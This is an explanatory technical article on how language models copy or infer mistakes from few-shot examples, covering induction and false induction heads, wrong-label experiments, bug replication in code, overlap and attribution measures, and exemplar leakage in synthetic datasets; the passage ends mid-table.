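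In Llama-2-7B, the function vector heads found in earlier research are in the first 20 of the model's 32 layers, while the function induction heads are in the last three, so the two groups don't overlap. Ye and colleagues think function induction heads may be a special case of function vector heads that a model uses for the later steps of a task. Their evidence covers only shifts of numbers and letters, and they acknowledge that their circuit doesn't fully account for the model's behaviour.

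Through function induction, a model can pick up a faulty rule from a sample output and apply it in new text, even when the two share no words. The next section discusses this further, along with false induction heads, which copy wrong answers from the examples.

### From a short answer to a whole letter

Most of these experiments scored a single short answer. A letter is many tokens long, and different heads may matter at different points in it. Function vector heads could set the kind of text, such as a reply that thanks a customer and offers a remedy. Induction heads could drive copying from the sample once the model has written a few words that match it. None of these studies tested whether the heads divide the work this way.

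There is some evidence that induction heads matter more as a text gets longer. Kapl and colleagues found that removing them did more harm at later token positions. In the grown and looped models, this harm eventually exceeded the harm from removing function vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt's results on the loss measure also support this, although the gap between the two kinds of head shrank in larger models.

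Both results, though, come from models predicting existing text rather than writing their own. Copying a document's names and phrases lowers the loss on the rest of that document, but it would be a mistake in the reply to Tomas. A good score on later tokens therefore doesn't show how often a model would wrongly reuse a sample.

Feucht and colleagues' paraphrasing experiment comes closer, because the ablated models wrote whole sentences. But their prompts repeated one sentence to encourage an exact copy, while a prompt with a sample letter also gives a new customer, a new complaint and an instruction to write something else. A later section covers HAPAX, a training method that discourages copying from the start and offers another kind of test.

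## Why do mistakes in the examples come back in the output?

An induction head could have copied the misspelling "recieve" into the reply to Tomas, but it couldn't have produced "3+3=7" in the function induction experiments, because the models had to infer a wrong rule to get that answer.

A model might therefore repeat a mistake by copying it, or by inferring that the mistake is part of the job. The two explanations predict different outputs for some mistakes but not for others:

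| Mistake in the examples | Output if the model copies | Output if the model infers |
|---|---|---|
| A surface slip: "recieve" | "recieve" again, with other words spelled correctly | New misspellings, such as "beleive" |
| A wrong label: complaints filed as "praise" | "praise" for a new complaint | "praise" for a new complaint |
| A wrong rule: 1+1=3 | Only answers already in the prompt, such as 3 | New wrong answers, such as 3+3=7 |

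Most experiments on false examples use wrong labels, where the output alone can't separate the two. Researchers have had to look inside the model.

### Wrong labels and the critical layer

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) had models classify short texts from 14 datasets, covering tasks such as sentiment and news topics. The prompts contained up to 40 labelled examples. The labels were either all correct or all wrong because of a fixed swap, such as labelling every sports story "business" and every business story "science".

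GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, was 28 percentage points less accurate after 40 examples with swapped labels than after 40 with correct ones. The gap was 15 points when the labels were random and 12 when half of them were correct. On datasets with more than two classes, the examples with swapped labels made the model about twice as likely to choose the particular wrong label they taught as it was without examples, so it wasn't just confused by them.

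Halawi and colleagues then used the logit lens to read the model's prediction after each layer. In the early layers, accuracy was about the same whether the examples were right or wrong. Beyond a certain depth, which they call the critical layer, accuracy kept improving after correct examples but fell after wrong ones. In GPT-J, this difference appeared between layers 13 and 14, about halfway through the model, on all but two datasets. It appeared at layer 9 in Pythia-6.9B and between layers 13 and 17 in Llama-2-7B.

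When the examples were wrong, GPT-J's prediction after 16 layers was more accurate than its final answer on all but one dataset. The researchers call this overthinking. To find out which late components caused it, they set either the attention heads or the feed-forward networks in the late layers to zero. These are the average accuracies after swapped labels:

| Model | Full model | Without late attention heads | Without late feed-forward networks |
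|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0% | 46.1% | 42.9% |
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.6% | 38.0% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 44.4% | 44.8% |

In GPT-J, the late heads cause nearly all the accuracy loss from incorrect examples, and removing them lowered accuracy by only about one point when the examples were correct. Removing them didn't help in GPT-NeoX, the largest of the three models, so the evidence that late heads cause this loss comes mainly from GPT-J.

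### False induction heads

Halawi and colleagues suspected that mistakes come back because some attention heads find earlier examples of the same class and copy their wrong labels. They call these *false induction heads*. Such a head has to attend to labels, attend more to those from examples in the same class as the new item, and raise the logits of the labels it attends to.

They scored the first two properties together. If $a_i$ is the attention from the new item to the label of example *i*, and there are *L* possible labels, the score is

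$$\sum_{\text{same class}} a_i \;-\; \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\text{other classes}} a_i$$

They computed the score on a toy task in which the model sorts words into plants, sports and animals. Suppose the examples label tomato, garlic and kale as "sport", and the new word is "beet". A head that puts 60% of its attention on the plants' labels and 10% on the labels of each of the other two classes scores 0.6 − 0.2/2 = 0.5. A head that splits its attention equally among the three classes scores zero.

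An ordinary induction head couldn't do this by matching tokens, since "beet" hasn't appeared before. A head that does this has to match the word's class, which may be why such heads appear mostly after the critical layer.

The researchers set the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the total, to zero. This narrowed the accuracy gap between correct and swapped labels by 38.9% on average across the 14 datasets, and accuracy after correct examples fell only slightly. Removing five random heads barely helped. In the toy task, the five heads also raised the wrong label's logit by 6.5 more than the right label's, while the difference for random sets of five heads averaged about zero.

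The researchers had chosen the heads using only the toy task, so the effect on real datasets is good evidence that the heads play this role generally. But about 60% of the gap remained after the heads were removed. When only half the examples were wrong, removing the heads closed just 15% of the gap on average and widened it on some datasets.

It's also unclear whether the model copied the wrong labels or learned a new meaning for them. Halawi and colleagues tested this by replacing "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" in a sentiment task. They argued that if the model only learned which label goes with which class, its middle layers should behave the same way for both kinds of label. The middle layers beat chance only with the real words, which shows that they use the meaning of the labels, but not whether the late heads copy the wrong label or apply a rule.

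### What later work changed

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) found the same rise and fall in a newer model. The prompt contained eight examples, all labelled "cat", followed by a description of a dog. With the logit lens, "dog" ranked above "cat" in Llama-3.2-1B almost every time at layers 9 to 11, and never by layer 14. Accuracy also fell to 49% when the examples were evenly split between cats and dogs. Late layers can lose a right answer even after good examples, and Halawi and colleagues also saw milder signs of this.

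Later evidence gives less support to the idea that a few heads are responsible. In Pythia-1B, Liu removed the heads that did most to promote "cat" over "dog". The model still answered "cat", and it did worse than before when the examples were balanced. Yet replacing the outputs of four heads with the outputs they produce on balanced examples recovered 87.6% of the lost probability. Liu concludes that other heads take over when these are missing. Part of the difference may have a simpler explanation. Outputs taken from a balanced prompt can carry the label "dog", so the patch might add the right answer without removing the push towards the wrong one.

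*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) explains more fully how such labels get from the examples into the output. Gao and Gao studied three base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, using prompts with up to 12 labelled sentences. Many of the labels were invented words like "foo" and "bar", so the models couldn't know them from training.

1. Heads in the middle layers read each sentence and write its class into the state at the label that follows it.
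2. At the end of the prompt, the model works out the class of the new sentence.
3. About 90 heads in the upper layers attend to the labels stored with the same class and copy them.

These heads fit the description of false induction heads, but they copy correct, incorrect and made-up labels in the same way. The copying is also spread across several heads. In Qwen3-4B, no single head adds more than 0.2 to the logit, so a typical answer needs at least seven of them. That would explain why removing five heads closed only part of the gap in GPT-J.

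In this step, the model has to infer what kind of sentence it's reading before it can find the right example and copy its label as a token.

### Larger models can follow wrong labels more closely

A wrong label competes with what the word means. Gao and Gao measured both forces by exchanging meaningful labels, so that sentences about animals had the label "food" and the reverse. They compared the results with those for the normal labels. If the pull of the examples is *R* and the pull of the words' meaning is *P*, the right label leads by *R* + *P* when the labels are normal. When they are exchanged, the label that the examples teach leads by *R* − *P*. In the Qwen3 family, in log-odds:

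| Model size (parameters) | Pull of the examples, *R* | Pull of the meaning, *P* | Lead of the exchanged label, *R* − *P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 1.07 | 1.10 | −0.03 |
| 1.7 billion | 1.72 | 1.58 | 0.14 |
| 4 billion | 2.87 | 2.52 | 0.35 |
| 8 billion | 3.90 | 2.85 | 1.05 |

The smallest model gives the two labels about equal probability. The largest gives "food" about 2.9 times the probability of "animal" for a sentence about animals, because the examples label such sentences "food". Larger models also had more heads that suppress the meaning of the label words. In the 4-billion-parameter model, instruction tuning multiplied both the pull toward the examples' label and the pull toward the correct one by about 2.5, so the two stayed close in strength.

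By contrast, Kukreja and colleagues found that a single false statement had less effect in larger models. The two results seem to conflict, but the tests used different models and measures, and their prompts contained different amounts of evidence. A single false sentence looks like an error, while 12 examples that all swap the labels look like an instruction. Larger models may be better at telling the two apart, though neither study tested this.

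The problem also occurs outside transformers. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) tested Mamba2-1.3B, which carries information forward by a mechanism other than attention, and Zamba2-1.2B, which combines that mechanism with attention. Both gained little from correct examples and lost a lot of accuracy when all the examples were wrong. Attention heads may be how transformers imitate wrong labels, but other architectures have some way of doing it too.

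### Do models repeat bugs in code?

In longer work, code is a natural place to look for mistakes copied from the prompt. Neither of the two studies that could easily be read as evidence of this shows a model copying a bug from its prompt.

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, took 546 bugs that programmers had made and later fixed in open-source Java projects. They gave seven models the code before each faulty line and had them write the next line. GPT-4o reproduced the corrected line exactly in 27.7% of cases and the original bug in 27.8%. The researchers also counted a line as buggy if it was closer to the bug than to the fix. Of all GPT-4o's buggy lines, 82.6% were identical to the original bug, compared with 51.1% for GPT-3.5, 38.3% for GPT-4 and between 15% and 29% for the four open models.

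The prompt stopped before the bug, so the models couldn't have copied it from there. Guo and colleagues attribute the exact matches to memorised training data, which would mean the models recalled the bug. They inferred this from the matches and didn't check the training data. A model could also produce the same bug because it is an easy mistake to make.

Copying might produce a bug even when the code in the prompt is correct. In one of their examples, GPT-3.5 had to set the variable `iterator2` from the object `p2` but used `p1` instead, the same mistake the original programmer had made. The line above presumably sets `iterator1` from `p1`. If so, an induction head that copied `p1` from that correct line would produce the bug.

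Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, did put the bug in the prompt. They took the opening lines of short Python functions, reversed one operator (a plus became a minus, for example) and had four models finish the function. The share of finished programs that passed their tests was:

| What the model saw | Programs that passed |
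|---|---|
| Description and correct opening lines | 41–55% |
| Description and opening lines with one reversed operator | 0.5–3% |
| Description only | 4–9% |

One wrong operator made the opening lines worse than useless. But the bug was already in the program, so the tests could fail without the model repeating it. When Dinh and colleagues inspected the failures of the best model, CodeGen-2B, they found that in 90% of instances it had ignored the change and written its usual continuation. The model was failing to respond to the mistake, which is nearly the opposite of imitating it. Current coding models are much stronger, so the rates are of historical interest.

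Halawi and colleagues cite earlier work finding that OpenAI's Codex was more likely to write poor or insecure code when the prompt contained such code. A new function can have the same kind of weakness as an old one without sharing any of its text, so inference could explain this better than copying. In agent transcripts, the evidence leans toward copying. The repeated tool calls in *Feedback That Backfires* came mostly from the mere presence of the failed call in the context, as copying predicts.

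Researchers could test whether a model copies a bug or infers that its code should contain bugs by showing it a finished function with a bug and asking it to write a different function with new variable names. A copied bug would tend to come back with the surrounding text, while an inferred one could appear in a line that has no counterpart in the sample.

### Is the mistake part of the request?

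A model can't check with the author whether a misspelling such as "recieve" is deliberate. If the samples are there to show what a good result looks like, it is reasonable to reproduce their oddities. A novelist might want a character's letters misspelled, and a teacher might want wrong sums for a class to correct.

More examples make this reading more reasonable. Take made-up numbers. Suppose that 1% of people who write such prompts want misspelled letters, and that their samples always contain a misspelling. The rest are careless in one sample out of 20. After one sample with a misspelling, the chance that the author wants misspellings is

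$$\frac{0.01 \times 1}{0.01 \times 1 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 17\%$$

After two it is about 80%, and after three about 99%. Nobody has shown that models do this calculation for misspellings, but it suggests how a model could come to treat a repeated mistake as an instruction instead of an accident.

The experiments mostly fit this pattern. Wrong labels tended to affect GPT-J more as the number of examples grew. In tests by Ye and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B answered sums by the altered rule 33% of the time with four examples and 86% with 16. In Liu's tests, Qwen3-8B recognised 42% of the dogs when seven of the eight examples had the answer "cat", and none when all eight did.

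Copying could produce the same trend. If three samples all contain "recieve", an induction head finds three matches that lead to the same misspelling, and if all eight labels are "cat", it has no other label to copy. The order of the examples also matters. Liu found that one "dog" example raised accuracy on dogs from 0% to 100% when placed last but had no effect when placed first. Inference alone wouldn't predict this difference, because the example is about equally strong evidence in either place. A model that favours the most recent label would behave this way.

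Liu also argues against simple copying using a test in which the eight examples had five nonsense labels, such as "foo" and "vex". Four models put 42 to 67% of their probability on those five words and under 0.2% on "dog". Liu argues that false induction heads can't explain this because there's no single wrong label to copy. But a head with several matches can promote several tokens at once, so the result doesn't rule out copying. The low probability of "dog" is also weak evidence that the labels suppressed it, because in Liu's four-way version of the task, the right answer had a probability of 0.2% or less even with no examples, although it usually ranked above the other three labels.

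A misspelled word or other wrong string can come back after appearing only once, because an induction head needs only one earlier match, such as the "You should" before "recieve" in Orla's letter. A wrong rule seems to need more examples, since four wrong sums were usually not enough for Gemma to adopt one.

These differences suggest a test that varies the mistakes but keeps their number the same. One prompt would contain three sample letters that all misspell "receive" as "recieve". Another would contain three letters that each misspell a different word, say "recieve", "seperate" and "definately". If the model copies, its outputs from the second prompt should contain only those three misspellings, each less often than "recieve" appears in outputs from the first. If it infers that the author wants bad spelling, it should also misspell words that the samples in the second prompt spell correctly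 or don't contain. A zero-shot prompt would show how often the model makes these mistakes without samples.

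## How can reuse of examples be measured?

The misspelling test is easy to score because a program can search the outputs for a few strings. Other reuse is harder to measure because a reply and a sample letter share many words even if the model copied nothing. Researchers therefore need one method to find shared text and another to estimate how much of it came from the sample.

### Five measures

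Here *y* is the output, *e* is the sample output, and $|y|$ is the number of words in *y*. The worked figures compare Orla's letter with the faulty reply to Tomas, ignoring capitals and punctuation. Both texts have 22 words.

The *longest shared run* is the number of words in the longest unbroken sequence that appears in both texts. Here it is 12 words, from "We will make this right" to "recieve a new". Two texts rarely share a very long run by chance. But the measure doesn't count anything outside that run, including the seven words of "Dear Orla, thank you for writing to".

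The *n-gram share* counts every run of a fixed length. An n-gram is a sequence of *n* consecutive words, and the share is

$$O_n = \frac{\text{number of n-grams in } y \text{ that also occur in } e}{|y| - n + 1}$$

The reply contains 18 five-word sequences, and 11 of them occur in the sample, so $O_5$ is 61%. $O_8$ is 5 out of 15, or 33%. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024), which deals with test questions that turn up in training data, also describes a count of the words that belong to at least one shared n-gram. By that measure, 19 of the reply's 22 words overlap when *n* is 5, and 12 when *n* is 8. The paper recommends 13-grams for finding test questions in training data. At that length the reply has no overlap, although it changes only three words of the sample.

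*ROUGE-L*, which researchers developed to compare automatic summaries with human ones, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has $\mathrm{LCS}(y,e)$ words, the score is

$$F = \frac{2\,\mathrm{LCS}(y,e)}{|y| + |e|}$$

The reply and the sample share 19 words in the same order, so the ROUGE-L score is 86%. A copied sentence still scores high on ROUGE-L after small changes, but scattered matches on words such as "we" and "a" also raise the score.

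*Embedding similarity* compares meanings. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, *u* and *v*, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

Measuring similarity in meaning can detect a paraphrase such as "We'll fix the problem before the weekend", which has no word in common with Orla's letter. But any polite reply about faulty goods resembles that letter in meaning, so a high score is weak evidence of reuse.

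The last measure counts *distinctive items*, meaning names, numbers, misspellings and other details found only in the sample. The developer lists them beforehand. Orla's letter has five ("Orla", "Fenwick Lamps", "Friday", "recieve" and "shade"), and the reply repeats three. The count misses anything not on the list, and ordinary words on the list cause false alarms. *IdeaAnchor* (2026) counted how often models that write research proposals leaked reference material from their prompts, and some of the apparent leaks were only the word "criterion" in its normal academic sense.

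Two more invented replies show how the measures can disagree. The first is clean, and the second gets only the customer's name wrong:

> Dear Tomas, thank you for writing to Harrow Kettles. We are sorry about the crack. You should receive a new kettle.

> Dear Orla, we are sorry that your kettle cracked. Harrow Kettles will post a replacement today.

| Measure | Original faulty reply | Clean reply | Wrong name only |
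|---|---|---|---|
| Longest shared run | 12 words | 5 words | 2 words |
| Five-word n-gram share | 61% | 6% | 0% |
| ROUGE-L | 86% | 51% | 26% |
| Distinctive items | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The clean reply overlaps more with the sample than the reply that greets Tomas as Orla does. The item count is the most useful of the five measures for catching errors. The n-gram share is better for estimating how much a model copies in general, if there is a baseline to compare it with.

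### Why raw overlap misleads

Models, like people, write texts of the same kind in much the same way. *Accelerated Test-Time Scaling with Model-Free Speculative Sampling* (2025) examined 16 solutions that one small reasoning model wrote for competition mathematics. Up to 97% of the two-token sequences and 80% of the four-token sequences occurred more than once, including repeats within a single solution.

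Long runs of words can also recur without copying. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) sampled 100 continuations of each prompt from models trained with human feedback. On average, a quarter of a prompt's continuations shared a 25-gram, which is about a sentence, although the models generated each one without seeing the others. So if a developer uses the same model to draft the sample letters and write the replies, the model's stock sentences may appear in both without any copying.

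The rest of the prompt can also supply words that happen to match the sample. A dispute about copyrighted books shows how hard this is to correct for. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a paper about models that recall books from their training data, reported that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. It measured this as follows:

1. Give the model a summary of a passage, about half as long as the passage, and have it write the passage in the author's style. Do this 100 times for each passage.
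2. Compare each output with the whole book and mark every run of five or more matching words.
3. Cut from each run any five-word stretch that also appears in the summary, and keep the rest if at least five words remain.
4. Report the share of the book's words that fall in at least one surviving run.

Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues that this procedure is invalid, partly because the third step removes only contiguous text. In Cooper's invented example, the book contains "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh". The summary mentions a hobbit named Frodo and his companion Sam, who decide to go "down to the marsh". If the model writes the book's eight words exactly, the trimming removes none of them, because the longest stretch they share with the summary is four words. All eight words then count as memorised, although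 a capable model could have assembled them from the summary.

Cooper doesn't claim that all the matches arose this way, only that the procedure can't distinguish assembly from recall. A control in the criticised paper supports this concern. After fine-tuning on synthetic stories instead of real books, GPT-4o still scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*, up from 6.3% before fine-tuning, while its longest verbatim run stayed at 18 words. Cooper isn't a neutral reviewer, having published rival measures of book memorisation, but anyone can check the marsh example. Cooper thinks the paper also needed a control that ran the whole procedure on books published after the model's training, where any match must be a false positive.

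When we measure how much a model reuses a sample, the customer's complaint is another possible source of the same words. Suppose Tomas had written, "Can you make it right before Friday?" The promise "We will make this right by Friday" matches seven words of Orla's letter, but the model could have built it from "make", "right" and "Friday" in the complaint. Trimming wouldn't help, because the complaint and the promise don't share even two consecutive words.

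### The swap test

To measure reuse, a developer can write two sets of sample letters, A and B, that match in topic, length and layout but differ in names, promises and wording. The model answers the same complaints with A in the prompt and then with B, and the developer counts the spans from A that appear in each group of replies.

When the prompt contains B instead of A, replies can match A only through common phrasing, the complaints, the instructions or the model's training. Those sources are also present when the prompt contains A, so subtracting the number of matches to A in replies written with B from the number in replies written with A leaves the matches due to the examples.

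Suppose 62 of 1,000 replies contain an eight-word span of A when the prompt contains A, and 4 of 1,000 do when it contains B. The difference is 6.2% − 0.4% = 5.8 percentage points. Its margin of error at the usual 95% level is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.062 \times 0.938}{1000} + \frac{0.004 \times 0.996}{1000}} \approx 0.015$$

The examples cause such a span in 5.8% of replies, give or take about 1.5 percentage points. About 58 of the 62 matching replies wouldn't have matched without A.

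The margin holds only if the 1,000 replies are independent. If they are 20 replies to each of 50 complaints, replies to the same complaint will resemble each other. With a correlation of 0.1 between them, the margin grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1 + 19 \times 0.1} \approx 1.7$, to about 2.6 points. It's better to use many complaints with one reply each.

The choice of B also affects the estimate. If B shares a phrase with A, the subtraction removes genuine reuse of that phrase. If all of B's letters promise a repair "within ten days", they may make the model less likely to write "by Friday", which would make A's effect look too large. A third group of replies, from a zero-shot prompt, can expose this problem. Counting B's spans in the A and B groups as well gives a second estimate from the same replies.

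A simpler check compares the output with its source and then with a different text, to estimate how much overlap occurs by chance. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) used this check in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, which is mainly about the overuse of the phrase "rather than". They had models write research papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones, and tested whether the models were reciting the real papers from memory. They counted the 13-grams that each generated paper shared with the body of its source, excluding any that also occurred in the abstract, then repeated the count with a different source paper as a chance baseline.

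In the first drafts by three GPT models, between 0.01% and 0.27% of the 13-grams matched the source, and none matched the baseline. The longest matches were entries from standard reference lists, a widely reported table of dataset statistics, and the titles of the source papers. The titles were in the prompt, and excluding the abstract's n-grams didn't remove them. Excluding n-grams has the same weakness as the trimming that Cooper criticises, but it matters little here because leaked words can only raise the overlap, which was close to zero.

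This kind of baseline needs no extra model runs, so it suits a first look. For sample letters, it would compare replies written with A to the unseen letters in B. But B's phrases may be rarer or more common than A's. If A contains "thank you for writing to" and B doesn't, the baseline can't show how often that phrase would have appeared anyway. The swap test avoids this problem by counting the same phrases in both groups. Liu and Chu's entrainment measure makes a similar comparison with probabilities instead of counts.

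Even a clean result from the swap test can't show whether the model copied A's words or inferred a rule from them.

### Span length, tokenisation and near-copies

The swap test gives different answers for different span lengths. These invented results extend the example:

| Shortest span counted | Replies with A in the prompt | Replies with B in the prompt | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
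| 3 words | 71.0% | 64.0% | 7.0 ± 4.1 |
| 5 words | 18.0% | 6.0% | 12.0 ± 2.8 |
| 8 words | 6.2% | 0.4% | 5.8 ± 1.5 |
| 13 words | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.9 ± 0.6 |

When three matching words count as reuse, stock phrases such as "thank you for" produce most of the matches, and the effect of the examples is hard to see. At 13 words, nearly every match is copied from the examples, but the test misses most of the reuse. A length of five words finds the most reuse here, although a third of those matches would have occurred without the examples. A developer should choose the length before seeing the results, or report several lengths, to avoid picking the one that gives the preferred answer.

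Research on recalled training data usually counts only matches of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, according to Cooper. A 22-word letter is too short to contain such a match. The minimum is also stricter than necessary for prompt examples, because a handful of samples offers far fewer chances of an accidental match than a whole training set. Cooper accepts in a footnote that adding up short matches can be valid with a suitable negative control, and the replies written with B provide one.

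How software splits text into words also affects the count. The program that Cooper examined splits at punctuation, so "don't" counts as two words and a five-word match can contain fewer than five real words. Formatting can hide matches too. Zamaraeva and colleagues think GPT-4o's slightly higher overlap comes from near-copies of abstracts that the program didn't leave out because line breaks and hyphens in the PDF text kept them from matching the abstract.

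Software that compares an example with a model's output should treat capitals, hyphens and line breaks the same way in both texts. It shouldn't correct the spelling first, since changing "recieve" to "receive" would erase evidence that the model copied the misspelling.

Exact matching can miss a near-copy. If the model writes "We will make it right by Friday", one changed word splits the seven-word promise into two runs of three, and the count of matching five-word sequences drops to zero. The sentence still scores 86% on ROUGE-L, because six of the seven words match in order. Detecting paraphrases takes embedding similarity or a human reader. The swap test works with any of these measures, including the average embedding similarity to A's letters.

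### Which example did a phrase come from?

If the prompt contains several sample letters, the swap test shows the effect of the whole set. To find the letter responsible for a phrase, researchers remove parts of the prompt and measure how much less likely the same output becomes. The simplest version is *leave-one-out*. For a phrase *r* in the output, a prompt *C* and an example $c_i$, the score is

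$$s_i = \log p(r \mid C) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus c_i)$$

where $C \setminus c_i$ is the prompt without that example. Suppose that, given the reply so far, "We will make this right by Friday" has a probability of 30% with Orla's letter in the prompt and 0.2% without it. The score is $\ln 150$, or about 5. For a phrase that the model would have written anyway, it is close to zero.

Leave-one-out takes one extra run for each part that it removes. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, reduce this cost for long prompts:

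1. Remove a random set of sentences from the prompt and recompute the probability of the chosen output sentence. Repeat this 32 times or more with different random sets.
2. Fit a linear formula that predicts the result from the sentences that remained:

$$\log\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

Here $f(v)$ is the probability, and $v_i$ is 1 if sentence *i* was kept and 0 if it was removed. The weight $w_i$ is the score of sentence *i*, and the fitting method sets most of the weights to zero.

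Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested their method with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on question answering and news summaries. In one case, 32 runs of the model were enough for a context of 98 sentences. They measured how much the probability of the output fell when they removed the highest-scoring sentences. Their method matched or beat scores based on attention, gradients or embedding similarity. Attention did nearly as well for Llama but poorly for Phi, so a phrase may not come from the sentence that gets the most attention.

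A source can support a statement without having caused it. If Tomas's complaint asks for a repair by Friday, it supports a promise of that repair in the model's reply, but the example in the prompt, Orla's letter, may still have caused the promise. Finding the cause requires removing each in turn and checking whether the promise remains.

*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) estimates the leave-one-out score of every token at once. The method gradually reduces attention to tokens instead of deleting them. The number of runs depends on the required accuracy, not on the length of the prompt. The accuracy guarantee holds only if the model is "stable", meaning roughly that its output changes smoothly as attention to several tokens is reduced together. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues tested the method on a retrieval task with Llama-3.2-1B, a small model.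 With three to five sample letters, a developer can remove one at a time. The faster methods matter for prompts with hundreds of examples, or for scoring single words.

All leave-one-out methods have trouble with examples that share wording, however accurately they compute the scores. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studied questions about long documents that state the same fact in several places. The researchers hid the passage that a benchmark listed as the source of the answer. Across four models, 41–56% of correct answers stayed correct without that passage but not once the researchers hid every copy they had marked. The same should happen with sample letters that all promise a repair by Friday, although the study didn't test few-shot prompts.

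Suppose three letters contain the promise, and the promise's log-probability is −1 if at least one of them is in the prompt and −7 if none is. Removing any single letter changes nothing, so each scores zero under leave-one-out, but removing all three lowers the log-probability by 6. *Leave-one-in* instead measures the effect of each example alone, and would give every letter a score of 6. *PICASO* (2025) describes leave-one-in as measuring a context's absolute influence and leave-one-out as measuring its relative influence. Leave-one-out worked better in the paper's own test of finding the most relevant document for a question, so neither method is best for every purpose. If any one letter is enough to produce the promise, removing letters cannot show which one the model used.

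Some methods also try to separate what the prompt contributed from what the model already knew. One rule in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by their total. It credits any part of the prompt whose share is at least $1/k$, where *k* is the number of parts, and treats the other parts as things the model mostly knew already. Since the shares add up to one, at least one part gets credit if any score is positive. If three letters scored 0.02, 0.01 and 0 for "thank you for writing to", the first would get credit for a phrase the model would have written anyway. A minimum score, set using a swap test, would prevent this.

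Attribution also depends on text the model has already written. Suppose a reply uses "Orla" twice. When we score the second "Orla", an induction head could copy the name from the first. Removing the sample letter might then have little effect, so it is better to test the first use. A similar problem arises with models that write out their reasoning before they answer. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) treats a model's written thoughts as a separate source for its final response. If a name passes from the sample into the thoughts and from there into the letter, removing the sample while keeping the thoughts would make the sample appear to have no effect.

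### Reuse that the developer wants

Developers often include a sample because they want part of it repeated word for word. A reply to a complaint may need a fixed heading or a legal sentence such as "This offer does not affect your statutory rights". Paraphrasing that sentence would be a mistake, so a low overlap score would indicate a problem.

The measures can't tell wanted text from unwanted text, so the developer has to sort the contents of the sample before counting:

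| Kind of content | In Orla's letter | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Required | "thank you for writing to" | It appears in every reply |
| Optional | "You should … a new …" | Either is fine |
| Forbidden | "Orla", "Fenwick Lamps", "Friday", "recieve", "shade" | It appears only if the new task calls for it |

Two rates then replace the single overlap score. One is the share of required text that the reply keeps, and the other is the share of forbidden items that it contains. The faulty reply to Tomas keeps all the required text and contains three of the five forbidden items.

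It helps to report both leakage and output quality, since a prompt can prevent leaks but produce poor results. *IdeaAnchor* tested a method that compressed the reference material into single keywords. No content leaked, but the proposals scored only 0.522 for meeting their requirements.

Required text can also distort the swap test. If A and B both contain the legal sentence, it appears in both groups of replies and cancels out, but if only A contains it, every correct copy counts as a leak. Removing required text from the samples and replies before counting prevents this. Putting a marker in its place keeps the words on either side from joining into a false match.

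Some items are hard to sort. "Friday" is required if the firm always finishes repairs by the end of the week, and forbidden if somebody made that promise only to Orla. You can't tell which from the letter, and two people might disagree, so it helps to have them sort the items separately and compare results. The right category can also depend on the number of outputs. A thousand letters that open with the same sentence may suit a complaints department, but they would make poor synthetic data, which needs measures of diversity across the whole set.

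## What do few-shot examples do to generated datasets?

Developers also use few-shot prompts to generate synthetic data, which is model-written text for training or testing other models. A model given a few sample letters can write thousands more. A mistake that spoils one letter to Tomas can recur in thousands of items, because every prompt draws on the same few examples.

### From a few seeds to a dataset

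Researchers call the items that start the process seeds. *Self-Instruct* (2022), an early method for generating training instructions, began with 175 tasks that people had written, 25 of them classification tasks. Methods of this kind repeat a loop:

1. Draw a few seeds at random and put them in a prompt.
2. Have the model write new items of the same kind.
3. Discard new items that are too similar to existing ones.
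4. Add the rest to the dataset and, in some versions, to the seeds.

Havrilla, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data*, found that many methods rely on a large set of seeds for their variety.

The filter in step 3 usually measures shared wording. *SeRL* (2025) uses the same kind of filter as Self-Instruct and drops a new instruction if its ROUGE-L score against any existing one is above 0.7. Among the replies in the previous section, this filter would remove the faulty letter to Tomas, which scored 0.86 against the sample, but keep the letter that got only the name wrong, which scored 0.26. An overlap filter can therefore catch near-duplicates but miss a leaked name.

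Step 4 can make leakage worse. *SeDi-Instruct* (2025) replaces some of its seeds with generated tasks, so the model's outputs become examples in later prompts. Suppose that a phrase occurs in a small share *s* of the seeds, that each prompt contains *k* examples, and that the model copies the phrase with probability *c* whenever it is in the prompt. About *ks* of the prompts contain the phrase, so its share among the new items is roughly

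$$s' = kc\,s$$

A phrase spreads if $kc$ is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. With five examples per prompt ($k = 5$) and a 50% chance of copying ($c = 0.5$), a phrase found in 1% of the seeds appears in 2.5% of the new items. If those items replace the seeds, it reaches about 6% in the next round. These numbers are made up, but they show why a copying rate that seems tolerable in a single batch may not be when each batch supplies the examples for the next.

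### Leakage and collapse

Exemplar leakage is a relation between an output and an example. Diversity collapse is a property of the whole set, in which the generated items are far more alike than the real items they imitate. Either fault can occur without the other, as in these invented sets of 1,000 replies:

| | Replies differ from one another | Replies are nearly the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Text from the samples returns** | The prompts use 200 different samples, and each reply copies the one in its prompt | Every reply greets Orla and promises a repair by Friday |
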